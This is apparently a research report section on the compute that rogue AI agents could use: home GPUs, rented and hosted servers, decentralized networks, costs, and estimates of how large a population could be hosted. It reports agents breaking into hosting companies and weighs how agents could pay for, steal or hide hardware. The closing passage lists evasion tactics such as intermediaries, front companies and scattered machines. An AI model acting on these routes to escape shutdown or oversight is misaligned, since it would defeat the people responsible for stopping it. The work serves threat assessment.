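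Laptops and many desktops sleep when idle, which pauses the agent until someone wakes the machine or changes its sleep settings. Phones and thin laptops also slow down after a few minutes of heavy work because they can't shed the heat. A desktop has better cooling, but a PC that draws 500 watts warms a room like a small electric heater, and its fans are noisy. Caktus set both cards below their normal power limits to keep the workstation cool and quiet. The lower limits should reduce prefill speed more than decode speed.

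An internet connection rarely limits an agent that runs on one machine, because the agent sends and receives only small amounts of text. Uploading a model from home takes much longer. At 20 megabits per second, a 13.5 GB file takes an hour and a half. Upload speed and delay matter even more when several homes share the work of running one model.

Electricity is cheap by comparison with the hardware. The cost is:

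cost per day = power in kilowatts × 24 × price per kilowatt-hour

If an RTX 5090 draws 400 watts, as on Caktus's workstation, and the rest of the PC draws 100, the machine uses 12 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs $2.40 at an assumed price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running Qwen3.8-27B at 70 tokens per second, the agent could attempt about 39 DeepSWE tasks a day, using about 6 cents of electricity on each. If it solved 39% of them, each solved task would cost about 16 cents.

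A Strix Halo machine that draws 150 watts at the wall would use 72 cents of electricity a day. But at 11 tokens per second with the dense model, a million tokens would cost 76 cents, compared with 40 cents on the RTX 5090. With an MoE model at 75 tokens per second, a million tokens on the same machine would cost 11 cents.

An RTX 5090 priced at $6,599 costs about $6 a day when spread over three years, two and a half times as much as the electricity to run it. Someone who already owns the card for gaming pays only for the electricity.

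## Running agents on rented GPUs

People can rent GPUs to run models far too large for a home computer. They pay by the hour or minute for a server in a data center and can load any open-weight model onto it. The model's developer has no control over that server, but the company that rents it out can switch it off.

Large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out GPUs alongside many other services. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, are smaller companies that specialize in GPUs. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai connect customers with the owners of individual machines, and some marketplaces pay the owners in cryptocurrency. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 GPU cloud providers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all rent from neoclouds, according to *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026).

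### The smallest server for three models

A model of about 30 billion parameters needs only one GPU. Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits takes up 20.7 GB with a 92,000-token context, so a rented 24 GB card is enough for one agent. With 8-bit caches, 16 such agents take up about 65 GB in total, so they fit on an 80 GB H100.

DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and takes up about 865 GB, according to the GPU rental company Spheron. Lambda lists a server with eight B200 GPUs as the minimum for running it. Eight older H200s are also enough, with 141 GB each and 1,128 GB in total. Nvidia publishes settings for running agents on them. Judging by memory alone, four B300s would also be enough, with 1,152 GB in total.

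Kimi K3 is too large for eight H200s, which have 1,128 GB of memory in total. Its files take up 1,561 GB, which is 433 GB too much even before counting any space for caches. Eight B200s have about 1,440 GB, which is also too little, and Spheron warns that the model fails to load on them. At exactly 4 bits each, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up only 1,400 GB, so an estimate based on that figure would wrongly suggest that the model fits on eight B200s.

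| Server | Total memory | DeepSeek V4 Pro (865 GB) | Kimi K3 (1,561 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H200s | 1,128 GB | fits | too small |
| 8 B200s | 1,440 GB | fits | too small |
| 16 H200s (two servers) | 2,256 GB | fits | fits |
| 8 B300s | 2,304 GB | fits | fits |
| 32 H100s (four servers) | 2,560 GB | fits | fits |

A user report on Hugging Face, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running the model on two linked servers. The weights took up 102.75 GB on each GPU, or 1,644 GB in total, which left about 38 GB per GPU for everything else. The total is larger than the model files, probably because some parts of the model have to be on several GPUs. One of the two programs the user tried couldn't load the model because of a memory bug.

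The model needs 32 H100s, although 24 would have enough memory (1,920 GB) to hold its weights. The software divides the model across the GPUs, and Hyperstack explains that the number of GPUs must divide evenly into both the model's 96 attention heads and the 7,168 numbers that represent each token inside it. Twenty-four divides 96 but not 7,168, and the next number that divides both is 32.

Compressing Kimi K3 to 2.5 bits per weight would shrink it to about 875 GB, small enough to fit on eight H200s. However, Nvidia says Moonshot AI trained the model to work with 4-bit weights from supervised fine-tuning onwards. It is unclear how much ability the model would lose at lower precision.

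These are the smallest servers that can run the models. GMI Cloud, another GPU provider, says Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 GPUs for a service with many users.

### The cost of an agent-hour

In July 2026, Hyperstack charged $64 an hour for 32 H100s, or $2 per GPU. This was a spot price, a discounted rate for machines the provider can take back at short notice. That month, Spheron listed eight B300s at $91.20 an hour in one place and "from $46.72" in another on the same page. The lower figure may also be a spot price.

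Running one agent on a large server is very expensive, but many agents can share the server, which lowers the cost per agent. The table assumes 16 agents on the small server and 100 on each of the large ones.

| Model | Server | Price per hour | Per agent-hour, one agent | Per agent-hour, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1 H100 | $2 | $2 | $0.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 B300s | $47 to $91 | $47 to $91 | $0.47 to $0.91 |
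| Kimi K3 | 8 B300s | $47 to $91 | $47 to $91 | $0.47 to $0.91 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 H100s | $64 | $64 | $0.64 |

Sharing GPUs makes each agent slower. With 100 agents running Kimi K3, each decode pass uses about 84% of the experts, if the router picks them evenly. The GPUs must then read about 1.3 TB of weights and 0.3 TB of cache per pass. Eight B300s can together read about 64 TB per second, which limits each agent to around 40 tokens per second. With sixteen agents on the H100, the limit is about 54 tokens per second each.

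If both servers reach half of these limits, a task with 100,000 output tokens and 12 minutes of tool use takes about an hour and a quarter with Qwen3.8-27B and just over an hour and a half with Kimi K3. Each attempt costs about $0.15 with Qwen3.8-27B and $0.74 to $1.44 with Kimi K3 on B300s. On DeepSWE with the mini-swe-agent harness, Kimi K3 solves 67.3% of the tasks, according to GMI Cloud, compared with about 40% for Qwen3.8-27B. A solved task would therefore cost about $0.40 with Qwen3.8-27B and $1.10 to $2.15 with Kimi K3. Qwen3.8-27B is cheaper for tasks it can solve, but Kimi K3 can solve some that Qwen3.8-27B would fail on every attempt.

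The server also costs money while it isn't doing useful work. Kimi K3 took 11 minutes to start on Hyperstack's 32 GPUs, which would have cost the customer about $12. Nvidia's settings for DeepSeek V4 Pro allow up to 90 minutes for the first launch. Renting eight B300s for 30 days costs between $34,000 and $66,000, and renting one H100 for the same period costs $1,440. An agent that had to cover its own rent would need a steady income or money from someone else.

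For a small model that runs all day, buying a GPU is cheaper than renting one. An RTX 5090 at home costs about $8.40 a day, including electricity and depreciation over three years, while renting an H100 costs $48.

### Using a model that someone else hosts

An agent can run on a different machine from its model. If its harness calls a model that another company hosts, an old laptop or a small virtual server is enough to run the harness, unless the tools need more powerful hardware.

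A hosted model is usually cheaper as well, because the company can keep its GPUs busy with many customers' requests. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* puts the cost of serving that model at $0.30 per million tokens, at large cloud companies' GPU prices and 50 tokens per second for each user. The test used single chat questions with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, so the cost is $2.70 per million output tokens. One agent alone on eight B300s at the same speed generates 180,000 tokens an hour, at a cost of $260 to $507 per million. To match the $2.70 cost, the renter would need 96 to 188 agents generating tokens constantly.

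This compares a renter's costs with a host's costs, and the host would normally add a profit. But actual prices can also be very low. A full attempt at The Last Ones, a simulated attack, cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. That would rent eight B300s for at most a minute and a half.

The owner of an agent that runs on rented GPUs gives up control to the host. The host receives the agent's instructions, the files it reads and the results of its tools, and can keep a record of them. The host can also close the account, which stops the agent at once unless the agent has another model to use. Several companies may host the same open-weight model, but a closed model is available only from its developer and the developer's partners.

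A company that can observe an agent may still fail to notice what it does. By Anthropic's account, Alibaba collected Claude's answers for months, so even a company that looks for misuse can be slow to stop it. Many other hosts promise not to keep customers' text, which protects privacy but leaves them with less to examine later. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity Monday* that the security company Dragos found several hosts breaking this promise, and that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, removed 125 listings that had promised not to store data.

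### What GPU providers know about their customers

A company that only rents out the GPUs sees much less than one that hosts the model. It usually has the customer's name, contact details and payment method. Large orders normally involve a contract and a credit check, and the big cloud companies often limit how many GPUs a new account can use. An individual who wants one GPU for an afternoon may need little more than a payment card.

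Once the server is running, providers can typically see how busy its GPUs are and how much network traffic it sends. Monitoring screens that Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt saw during their tests also showed the number of requests to a model. Providers can't tell from this what an agent is trying to do, because a company's customer-service agents and a population of rogue agents could produce much the same load. Customers with valuable secrets insist that providers see even less. According to Nanos and colleagues, the leading AI companies rent whole machines and generally give the operator read-only access. A provider that is given a reason to act can still cut off a server's power or network connection without knowing what runs on it.

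US providers screen customers because sanctions law forbids them to do business with listed people and companies. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule that would make American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those who trained very large models. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement a year later. By the end of 2025, the department had not issued a final rule, and no general federal rule required GPU providers to identify their customers as banks must.

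The European Union's NIS2 directive requires cloud companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents, but doesn't require them to verify every customer. Chinese cloud companies verify customers under the country's real-name rules.

In 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu presented as a response to advanced models that escape their guardrails, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Stopping a rogue model is a different problem from knowing who rents GPUs, but an order to shut one down would be of little use if nobody could find the server.

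### Whether stricter checks would help

The case for stricter checks is that powerful servers are expensive and comparatively few companies rent them out. A record of who controls each server would help investigators trace an agent and reach the person responsible. Requiring providers to confirm that a real person is behind each account would also make it harder for an agent to open one by itself.

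Identity checks designed to find people who train frontier models would miss almost everyone who only runs one. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who proposed in 2023 that GPU providers check their customers' identities, were mainly concerned with customers who could train such models. The revoked executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a training run. Eight GPUs that each sustained a quadrillion operations per second would need about 400 years to reach it, yet eight B300s can run 100 agents on Kimi K3.

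A threshold low enough to cover a single server would apply to many ordinary businesses, universities and hobbyists, who would have to give identity documents to companies that might not store them safely. Small providers would bear a larger share of the cost, and some customers would move to countries without such rules. These are good reasons to limit how much information a provider must collect, but weaker reasons not to check the identity of someone who rents a server for tens of thousands of dollars a month.

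Identity checks also don't stop an agent that misuses its owner's legitimate account or breaks into a server someone else has rented. Stopping those agents depends on the provider's security.

### Sutskever's warning about neoclouds

MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs* describes a 2026 post by Sutskever, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and former chief scientist of OpenAI. He wrote that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity and that the next agents to go rogue successfully will try to take one over to run more copies of themselves. He urged neoclouds to strengthen their security substantially and asked companies with strong security models to help them.

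There is good evidence that security at many neoclouds is weak. Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 groups of servers from 25 providers, using only publicly known weaknesses, some more than three years old. At some providers, they could see information about other customers, who in one case included banks, phone companies and a national intelligence agency. At another, they used two accounts of their own to show that one customer could run commands on another's machines. That provider's systems also served a company that hosts open models for the public, so text from that company's users was exposed too.

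The problems were often easy to fix. Some software was years out of date, and some providers relied on a single barrier between customers, so one mistake could expose them. Within the 90 days the testers allowed, every provider either confirmed a fix or had one the testers could verify. Together was the only neocloud the testers knew of that paid outsiders to report flaws. SemiAnalysis, which published the tests, sells research on this market, but its detailed account of what went wrong makes the findings more credible than a general warning would be.

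Break-ins at AI hosting companies have continued. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues list recent breaches at Lightning AI, which rents out GPUs, and at Fireworks, which hosts models, but they don't attribute either one to a rogue agent. The Fireworks breach also affected Cursor, Notion and Uber.

The other half of Sutskever's warning, that agents will go after GPUs to copy themselves, is a prediction. It followed the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems and gained control of several groups of servers within days. But OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a security test rather than more computing power. An agent with a different goal might well want more GPUs to run more copies of itself and do more work.

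Keeping those copies running would be harder than breaking in. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on July 13, four days after it began. A large model would also occupy at least four to eight stolen GPUs continuously, and a paying customer would probably notice they were missing. A 27-billion-parameter model on one idle GPU would be less conspicuous but also a much less capable agent.

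## Running agents on decentralized networks

The term "decentralized network" can refer to a marketplace or to a system for sharing the work of running one model. On a marketplace such as Akash or io.net, many owners rent out whole machines, and a customer runs a model on one of them. An agent there runs as fast as on any other rented GPU. A system that splits a model across machines in different places can run one too large for any single machine, but an agent that uses it is usually much slower because every token has to pass through all the machines.

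### Marketplaces for whole machines

On Akash, a customer publishes a description of the machine and program they want, machine owners bid for the job, and the customer chooses a bid. The customer pays through a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. io.net lists GPUs from many owners and can group several into a cluster.

A marketplace helps a customer find a machine, but the machine must still have enough memory for the model. A good gaming graphics card can run Qwen3.8-27B, but few people have a server at home large enough for Kimi K3.

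### How machines share one model

Each layer of a language model needs only the output of the layers before it, so a model can be split across machines that each run several consecutive layers. This is called pipeline parallelism. *Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known system that does this over the internet.

To generate a token with Petals, the user's computer converts the previous token into a list of numbers, called activations, and sends it to the first machine. That machine runs its layers, updates its own part of the KV cache and sends a new list to the next machine. The last machine returns its result to the user's computer, which calculates the probabilities and picks a token. The machines can't start on the next token until this one has been picked.

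The weights and the cache stay on the machines that hold them, so the network carries little data for each token. Kimi K3 represents a token with 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits each. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second can send that in 6 milliseconds.

Reading a long input requires sending much more data between machines. The activations for 92,000 tokens come to 1.3 GB, which takes almost nine minutes to cross one such link. The machines can send the activations in chunks so that all the links are in use at once, but the slowest link still limits how fast they can read the input.

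### Time per token

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, add up the time spent on machines and links:

time per token = sum of computing times + sum over links of (delay + data ÷ bandwidth)

Suppose ten people with 24 GB RTX 4090s run DeepSeek-V4-Flash together. At 4.5 bits per weight, the model takes up 160 GB, or 16 GB per card. Each token uses 13 billion parameters, so the cards read a total of about 7 GB per token, one card after another. That takes at least 7 milliseconds and probably about 15.

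If the user's machine is one of the ten, each token crosses ten links, including the one back to the start. At 50 milliseconds per link, this takes 500 milliseconds. The cards' processing time brings the total to 515 milliseconds per token, or just under 2 tokens per second. At that speed, writing 100,000 tokens takes more than 14 hours. Each card is idle 99.7% of the time, so faster cards would hardly help. Kimi K3 would need about 70 such cards. Crossing 70 links takes 3.5 seconds per token, so the same task would take four days.

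In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) report measurements that match this formula for short chains. When they ran Llama 2 70B on three servers and raised the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100, speed fell from 2.29 to 1.57 tokens per second, which is 0.20 seconds more per token. The formula predicts the same increase, from four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds. With BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on 12 smaller servers, the longer delay added 0.95 seconds per token instead of the predicted 0.65, so something else seems to slow long chains as well.

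The best way to speed up a chain of machines is to use fewer of them. Quantizing BLOOM from 16 bits to 8 reduces the number of 8 GB graphics cards it needs from 44 to 22, which roughly halves the delay. Chen and colleagues moved the KV cache into ordinary RAM so that a 30-billion-parameter model fit on two cards instead of three. On a 20-megabit connection, this raised total output by 22%, even though RAM is slower than the cards' own memory.

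### Tensor parallelism and pipelining

Data centers often use tensor parallelism, which divides every layer among several GPUs so that they work on the same token at once. The GPUs must combine their results after each layer. Each exchange takes microseconds inside a server, but over a network with 50-millisecond links, a 60-layer model would take at least 3 seconds per token. Adding machines would not reduce that time, because the number of exchanges depends on the number of layers.

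A pipeline has far fewer exchanges, and it can serve several agents at once. While the second machine works on one agent's token, the first can start on another's. In the ten-machine example, ten agents would get about 19 tokens per second in total, but each would still get just under 2. One agent can't keep all the machines busy because each of its tokens depends on the one before.

Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025) argues that splitting a batch of requests into smaller groups doesn't raise total output when memory speed is the limit. A machine takes about as long to read the model's weights for 16 requests as for 32, so two groups of 16 take about twice as long as one group of 32. Chen and colleagues' results show that grouping does help when the network is the limit. It raised output by 40% at 20 megabits per second and by 5% at 250, but gave no benefit at 500.

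### When a machine drops out

When a machine disconnects, the chain loses the part of the KV cache stored on it. If each machine drops out once a day on average, a chain of ten loses one every 2.4 hours, or about six times during the 14-hour task above. A chain of 70 loses one about every 20 minutes.

Petals can recover when a machine disappears because it keeps a copy of all the activations the user's computer has sent to each group of layers. It finds another machine with the same layers and sends it the saved activations, which the new machine uses to rebuild the cache. Borzunov and colleagues tested this with a small version of BLOOM and texts of 1,024 tokens. When one transfer in 1,000 failed, Petals generated 7.8 tokens per second, compared with 0.5 for software that started over after each failure. Without failures, the other software was faster, at 15.5 tokens per second compared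 with 10.7 for Petals.

Recovery takes longer for an agent with a long context. Sending 1.3 GB of saved activations at 100 megabits per second takes almost two minutes, and the new machine also has to process them. If no other machine already holds the missing layers, the new machine has to download them first, which takes about 21 minutes for 16 GB at that speed.

*Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that measures the speed of machines and the links between them every second or two and routes new requests around machines that have left. It reassigns model layers across the whole network only if some layers have no host or the load becomes very uneven.

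### Measured speeds

Borzunov and colleagues also tested Petals on 14 real servers in Europe and North America, some in people's homes and others in university labs. BLOOM generated 0.83 tokens per second, about five times the theoretical speed of one GPU fetching the weights from RAM. Petals' *Run LLMs at home, BitTorrent-style* gives higher speeds for later models.

More recent systems have improved total output more clearly than the speed of a single agent. Tong and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on seven gaming cards in separate data centers, with an average delay of 10 milliseconds, and completed up to 3.6 times as many requests as an older system. But a quantized copy of that model fits on a single RTX 5090. Chen and colleagues' system, BloomBee, generated 67 tokens per second across 32 requests, or about 2 for each, over 20-megabit links. Its total was 1.76 times that of Petals.

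Prime Intellect has put a similar system into production for models the size of DeepSeek-R1, using GPUs that anyone can contribute. It is meant to generate training data, so total output matters more than the speed of each answer.

The fastest result for one user comes from Shard, an experimental program described in Starlog's *Shard*. It uses speculative decoding with the drafting model on the user's computer, so the large model can check several tokens in one trip around the network. This raised the speed of a 671-billion-parameter model from 1.87 to 30 tokens per second.

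| System | Model | Machines | Tokens per second for one user | Time for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals | BLOOM-176B | 14 servers on two continents | 0.83 | 33 hours |
| Petals | Falcon 180B | volunteers' machines | up to 4 | 7 hours |
| Petals | Llama 2 70B | volunteers' machines | up to 6 | 4.6 hours |
| BloomBee | LLaMA-30B | three RTX 5090s | 2 | 13 hours |
| Shard, without drafting | 671B model | GPUs across the internet | 1.87 | 15 hours |
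| Shard, with drafting | 671B model | GPUs across the internet | 30 | 56 minutes |

Shard's result is promising but needs confirmation. About five drafted tokens passed each check, which alone would raise the speed to only about 9 tokens per second. The rest of the speedup must come from a faster drafting model and from sending several chunks into the pipeline at once. Shard handles only one request at a time and stops if any machine fails. Every machine must accept incoming connections from the internet, which most home routers block by default.

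Drafting is less useful on a busy network because each drafted token adds activations that must be sent over every link. With 32 simultaneous requests, Chen and colleagues found drafting worthwhile only on a data-center connection.

Machines in one home avoid most of the internet's delay but can still be slow. *Prima.cpp* reports 674 milliseconds per token, or about 1.5 tokens per second, for a 70-billion-parameter model on four ordinary devices. A 32-billion-parameter model with speculative decoding reached 26 tokens per second.

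### How much hardware the networks have

Published totals are a poor guide to how many agents a network could run. In *The $500B Question*, an article on the blog of a company that sells blockchain services, Noda puts decentralized computing at more than 435,000 "GPU containers". A container is a software environment, so this figure doesn't show how many GPUs are available or how much memory they have. If each container had its own H100, the network would be larger than Anthropic's New Carlisle data center, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

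Hardware that has worked together on one job is better evidence. The largest active training network that Epoch AI found was Templar, which ran on the Bittensor blockchain and sustained about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A leading AI data center could sustain about 300 times as many. Templar allowed up to 20 participants at a time, each with eight B200s, for a maximum of 160 GPUs. At two eight-GPU servers per copy, those GPUs could hold ten copies of Kimi K3.

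Volunteers could supply more computing power. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, almost three times Templar's figure. But those computers worked on separate pieces of a problem, whereas computers that split a model between them have to exchange data for every token.

### Qureshi's claim about rogue AI

Haseeb Qureshi, managing partner of the cryptocurrency investor Dragonfly, claimed in 2026 that permissionless GPU networks (those anyone can use without approval) and crypto wallets already supply all the infrastructure a rogue AI needs. He argued in a podcast interview, Bankless' *Haseeb Quereshi* (2026), that the law can't be enforced against an independent agent because nobody can jail it.

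Qureshi is right about wallets, since a program can create one by generating a random key, without a bank or an identity check. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) describes efforts by both crypto and ordinary payment companies to let agents spend money. An agent still has to earn or steal the money and keep it safe. Qureshi himself wasn't convinced that agents could be trusted with large sums, according to *Kraken's co-CEO could trust AI with 100% of his crypto* (Nijkerk, 2026).

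He is partly right about GPUs. With enough cryptocurrency, an agent could probably rent a gaming card from a stranger and run a 27-billion-parameter model. A server for Kimi K3 is much harder to find and to afford. Someone can also block or remove nearly every part of this infrastructure:

| What the agent uses | Who can cut it off | What the agent could do next |
|---|---|---|
| A rented machine | its owner, data center or internet provider | rent another |
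| A marketplace | whoever runs its website and matching software | use another, or deal with owners directly |
| Stablecoins (digital currency tied to the dollar) | the company that issues them | use a currency without an issuer, such as Bitcoin |
| A download site for weights | the site's operator | use a copy stored elsewhere |

None of these measures would stop an agent that had money and copies of itself elsewhere, because the authorities would have to find each machine separately. But they can order a machine's owner to switch it off and punish an owner who refuses.

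The agent would also depend on strangers who could spy on it or steal from it. The owner of a rented machine can usually read its memory, including the key to any wallet the agent keeps there. Hardware that encrypts memory while a program runs reduces this risk, but Starlog notes that it is found in data centers, not gaming PCs. When a model is split across machines, each machine has access to the activations it processes, which reveal part of the text.

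Some networks described as permissionless rely on ordinary companies. Participants in Templar's largest training run exchanged their work through Cloudflare, an American internet company, and a program called a validator selected whose work to accept. An order to Cloudflare could have interrupted the run, at least until the participants moved to other storage.

Qureshi's claim is therefore plausible for a few small agents with money, but much less so for a large population running the best open models. Having somewhere to run also doesn't mean an agent can keep itself running.

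### Fine-tuning on scattered machines

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. Besides the parameters, the machine has to store a gradient for each one, which indicates how to change it, and running averages of past gradients. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter:

memory for full fine-tuning ≈ 16 × parameters

This gives 2.8 TB for BLOOM, which agrees with the "almost 3 TB" that Borzunov and colleagues estimate. Qwen3.8-27B would need 432 GB, the combined memory of 18 RTX 4090s.

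Methods such as LoRA, which train only a small set of added parameters, avoid most of this overhead. In Petals, the user's computer stores the added parameters, while the other machines run the original layers and send gradients back. Several users can train different sets of parameters using the same machines at once. An agent could use this method to teach a model a narrow skill or repair some of the damage from quantization.

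### Training new models over the internet

In ordinary training on several machines, each machine works on different text, and they all exchange gradients after every step. Epoch AI calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years.

Low-communication training reduces how often participants exchange data and how much they send. In DiLoCo, each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before they combine their changes. Participants can also send only the largest changes, using only a few bits for each. These shortcuts make training less efficient, especially with many participants. Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 participants might need six times as much computation as a single data center to get the same result.

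*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest completed run of this kind, which used this approach. At least 70 participants helped train a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, with an average of 17 contributing at a time. Participants exchanged their changes to the model every 30 steps, compressed 146-fold, and the GPUs spent about 94% of the time computing.

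Participants' connections were probably faster than a typical home's. Lidin and colleagues report limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, with exchanges that averaged 70 seconds. But each participant's compressed changes come to about 2 GB, which would take over two minutes to upload at 110 megabits per second, so participants must have had more bandwidth or sent some of the data while their GPUs were computing. The hardware wasn't typical of homes either, since each participant needed at least eight B200s.

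Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026) says people would have been pleased to use it in 2023 or 2024. The model would make a poor agent, because even its chat version was trained on texts of at most 8,192 tokens.

Splitting the model itself would let people with smaller machines take part in training. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports training a 100-billion-parameter model across 48 A100s, each of which held about a sixteenth of the model. By compressing activations 64-fold, the system reached about 65% of the speed of GPUs in one place. But the GPUs were in five American data centers, and the run stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens per second, the system would take almost four years to match Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens.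 Cruz's team plans to later add consumer hardware and open the system to anyone.

Reinforcement learning is better suited to scattered machines, because most of the work is generating attempts at problems. Each machine that can hold the model can do this separately and send back only text. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way with help from more than 800 machines.

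Larger projects are still at an early stage. Covenant-72B's developers left the Bittensor network in a dispute over how it was run. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a successor project's plans for a model more than ten times the size of Covenant-72B. The project has released a 10-billion-parameter model. Its next model has 110 billion parameters, but greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes an untrained starting version with random weights.

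At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized training runs used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest frontier models. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which is within the range of those earlier runs. The computation used in decentralized training had been growing 20-fold per year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both rates continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that these networks can gather enough hardware this decade. For now, a rogue population of agents would do much better to download and fine-tune an open model than to train its own.

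## How many agents a rogue population could host

The hardware that a rogue population controls limits how many agents it can run at once:

agents hosted = machines that fit the model × share obtained × uptime × agents per machine

The share obtained is the fraction of suitable machines the agents manage to rent or break into. Uptime is the fraction of time those machines spend running agents. Adding the results for each type of host gives the total population. Nobody has found a rogue population, so this is an estimate of how large one could be if it survived and spread, not of how likely that is.

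### An estimate for three models

The table covers Qwen3.8-27B on gaming PCs, Kimi K3 on rented servers with eight B300s each, and a stolen frontier model on the same kind of server.

| Host and model | Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming PCs, Qwen3.8-27B | Machines that fit | 5 million | 17 million | 37 million | survey and sales data |
| | Share obtained | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | assumption |
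| | Uptime | 10% | 25% | 50% | assumption |
| | Agents per machine | 1 | 1 | 1 | memory calculation |
| | Agents hosted | 50 | 4,250 | 185,000 | |
| Rented servers, Kimi K3 | Machines that fit | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | assumption |
| | Share obtained | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | assumption |
| | Uptime | 50% | 80% | 95% | assumption |
| | Agents per machine | 50 | 100 | 150 | memory calculation |
| | Agents hosted | 25 | 2,400 | 142,500 | |
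| Rented servers, stolen model | Servers per copy | 4 | 2 | 1 | assumption |
| | Agents hosted | 0 | 1,200 | 142,500 | other inputs as for Kimi K3 |

The low figure for gaming PCs counts only graphics cards with at least 24 GB of memory. The other two figures also count 16 GB cards, which can hold the 3-bit version of the model. Uptime is low because owners play games on these machines and switch them off.

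Infecting 1% of machines would be very successful for a worm. Conficker, one of the largest computer worms, infected several million Windows PCs in 2008 and 2009, when about a billion PCs were in use. But Conficker was a small program that left the computer usable. A model that fills a 16 GB graphics card would make most games run badly, so owners would have more reason to look for the cause.

The size of a stolen model is also uncertain. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes the internal model behind most of the attack as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose size is secret. The table assumes the weights take up 8 TB in the low case, 4 TB in the middle case and 1.5 TB in the high case. In the low case, the population obtains one server but needs four for a single copy, so it can't run the model.

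Kimi K3 and the stolen model would need the same servers, so the total can include only one of them. With Kimi K3, the population comes to 75 agents in the low case, 6,650 in the middle case and 327,500 in the high case. The low and high totals each combine several extreme values, so they are less likely than results nearer the middle.

The next table changes one input at a time from its low to its high value and leaves the others at their middle values.

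| Input changed | Agents on gaming PCs | Agents on Kimi K3 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Share obtained | 425 to 42,500 | 240 to 24,000 |
| Machines that fit | 1,250 to 9,250 | 800 to 8,000 |
| Uptime | 1,700 to 8,500 | 1,500 to 2,850 |
| Agents per machine | no change | 1,200 to 3,600 |

The share of hardware that rogue agents could obtain affects the estimate most and has the least evidence behind it. That share depends much more on how well agents can break into computers, pay for access and avoid detection than on how much hardware exists.

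The cost of renting servers gives a rough check on the share. The middle case needs 30 servers, which would cost $1 million to $2 million a month. The high case needs 1,000, which would cost about $410 million to $800 million a year. The blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis estimated that ransomware victims paid criminal groups a total of about $814 million in 2024. Unless it stole the servers, a population in the high case would therefore need an income of about half to nearly all of that total.

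### Compared with a frontier lab

Anthropic's New Carlisle data center has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. At 100 Kimi K3 agents per 32 H100s, that site alone could host about 940,000 agents. The middle estimate for rented servers, 2,400 such agents, is about 0.26% of that number, and the high estimate is about 15%.

AI companies already run more agents than the middle estimate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that one group of security experiments at OpenAI in July 2026 launched tens of thousands of agents.

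A rogue population would have to use some of its computing power to find new machines, earn money and avoid detection, while a company can put nearly all of its agents to work on whatever it wants done.

### The dispute over access to GPUs

People who study rogue AI disagree about what share of the world's GPUs agents could obtain. One side points out that nobody tracks most of the GPUs already sold. An agent could pay people to buy graphics cards in shops, route deliveries through intermediaries, or set up a company that looks like an AI startup. It could then place the machines in ordinary offices or with hosting firms that do little to check their customers. At current prices, 1,000 RTX 5080s would cost about $2 million. If they were split into groups of ten, each group would draw less than 5 kilowatts, which is hard to notice from outside.

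If these groups used separate accounts and different security methods, investigators who found one wouldn't be led to the others. Strict rules in the United States and its allies might not help much either, because other countries could keep looser ones. One participant in the debate reports renting three eight-H100 servers without an identity check.

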